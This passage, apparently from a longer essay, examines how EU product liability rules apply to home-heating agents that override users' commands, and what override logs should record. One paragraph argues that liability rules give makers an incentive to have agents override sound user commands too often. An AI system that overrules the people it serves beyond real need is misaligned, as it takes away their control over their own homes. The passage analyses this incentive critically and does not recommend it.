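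This closes part of Matthias's gap, since the maker can be liable for a decision it didn't predict. Another defence leaves some of the gap open. A maker is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. It might use this defence for behaviour the agent had learned. But if engineers knew that learning software could weaken a rule it rarely used, the defect was discoverable, even though nobody could have predicted which weekend it would matter. Member states may remove this defence, within limits.

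If a defect and the user's own fault together caused the damage, a court may reduce or remove the maker's liability. The directive sets no percentages. If a court put a quarter of the responsibility for an €8,000 repair on the user, it would award her €6,000. She could argue that the maker sold the frost rule for people who forget about frost, so forgetting should reduce her award only slightly. The fault of someone for whom she is responsible, such as a young child, can also reduce the award.

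A maker owes the user the same compensation for a defective product even if a mistake by a third party, such as the installer, contributed to the harm. The directive doesn't make an installer liable for merely fitting the system, but an installer who substantially modifies it without the maker's consent and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. To claim against an installer for a badly placed sensor, the user would usually have to rely on national contract or negligence law.

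Companies can't use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person, so app terms making the user responsible for every setting would not protect the maker. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside any commercial activity. That could matter to a household that builds its own system from volunteers' code.

### A cold evening is not damage

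The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a cold evening or the loss of a choice. In the third version of the frosty weekend, the user therefore has no claim under the directive for being overruled or for the gas alone. She may have one under her contract or other national law, which the directive leaves in place.

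The same distinction would matter in a case like the Colorado lock. Colorado is outside the directive's reach, but under similar rules most of the 22,000 customers would have had nothing to claim for. Someone who suffered heatstroke could claim if the thermostat was defective, though the maker might answer that it had worked as designed. A court would then have to decide whether people are entitled to expect that they can cool a dangerously hot room, taking into account how the company presented the product.

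This gives makers an incentive to override too often. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that turning off the heating will lead to an €8,000 burst pipe for which the maker is liable. Obeying then costs the maker €80 on average. If it overrides the command instead, it owes nothing under the directive to the 99 users in 100 who knew what they were doing, although some of them may buy a different thermostat next time. In the earlier terms, the maker has to pay for much of L, the loss from obeying a mistaken command, but for very little of K, the loss from overriding a sound one. Liability partly offsets this incentive in cases like the burning boiler, where the override itself causes the damage.

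### What a record should contain

These questions can't be answered reliably unless somebody can reconstruct what happened. Bohn and colleagues call for systems that let people find out what went wrong and when, because users are often unaware of processes running in the background. A record of an override must include at least the command, the agent's reason, the rule it applied and the notice it gave. The table shows what the record might contain for the third version of the weekend.

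| Entry | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Heating off, from the user's phone, Friday 17:42 | Whether she asked for this, and how |
| Reason | Forecast of −6 °C, nobody at home | What information the agent had |
| Rule | Frost rule, minimum 7 °C, set by the installer on 12 October | Who decided that the agent could overrule her |
| Notice | Sent 17:43 with ten minutes to object, opened 21:10 | Whether she had a real chance to cancel |
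| Action | Heating restored to 7 °C at 17:53 | What the agent did, and when |

A shorter record, such as "Notice sent, no objection", could wrongly suggest that she had agreed, because it would omit that she opened the message more than three hours after the deadline. The log should also keep the forecast as the app displayed it to her. If she later cancels the override because the app shows mild weather, anyone reviewing the log can then see what she based her decision on.

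The reason given for an override should consist of the readings and settings the agent used, not an explanation that a language model wrote afterwards. If the agent relies on a neural network, an investigator may need the software version and the original inputs to rerun the decision.

Under the European Union rules, a court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has shown that her claim is plausible. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the maker has to prove otherwise. The injured person may have to disclose her own evidence too. But the duty covers only evidence that the maker has, and the directive doesn't require it to keep a log, so a maker that records little may have little to hand over. Even then, a court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows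 that a defect is likely.

A person harmed by a defective product generally has three years to bring a claim after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. Keeping every sensor reading for that long would create a detailed history of the household, including when the house was empty. Bohn and colleagues feared that police would demand data from people's wearable sensors to work out their intentions, and police could want a home's log for the same reason. In a shared home, one occupant could also use the log to watch another.

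An agent could keep full records only of overrides and safety failures, and delete routine readings after a few weeks. Storing a copy of these records on the thermostat as well as on the maker's server would let the user show what happened even if the maker shut down or deleted its copy.
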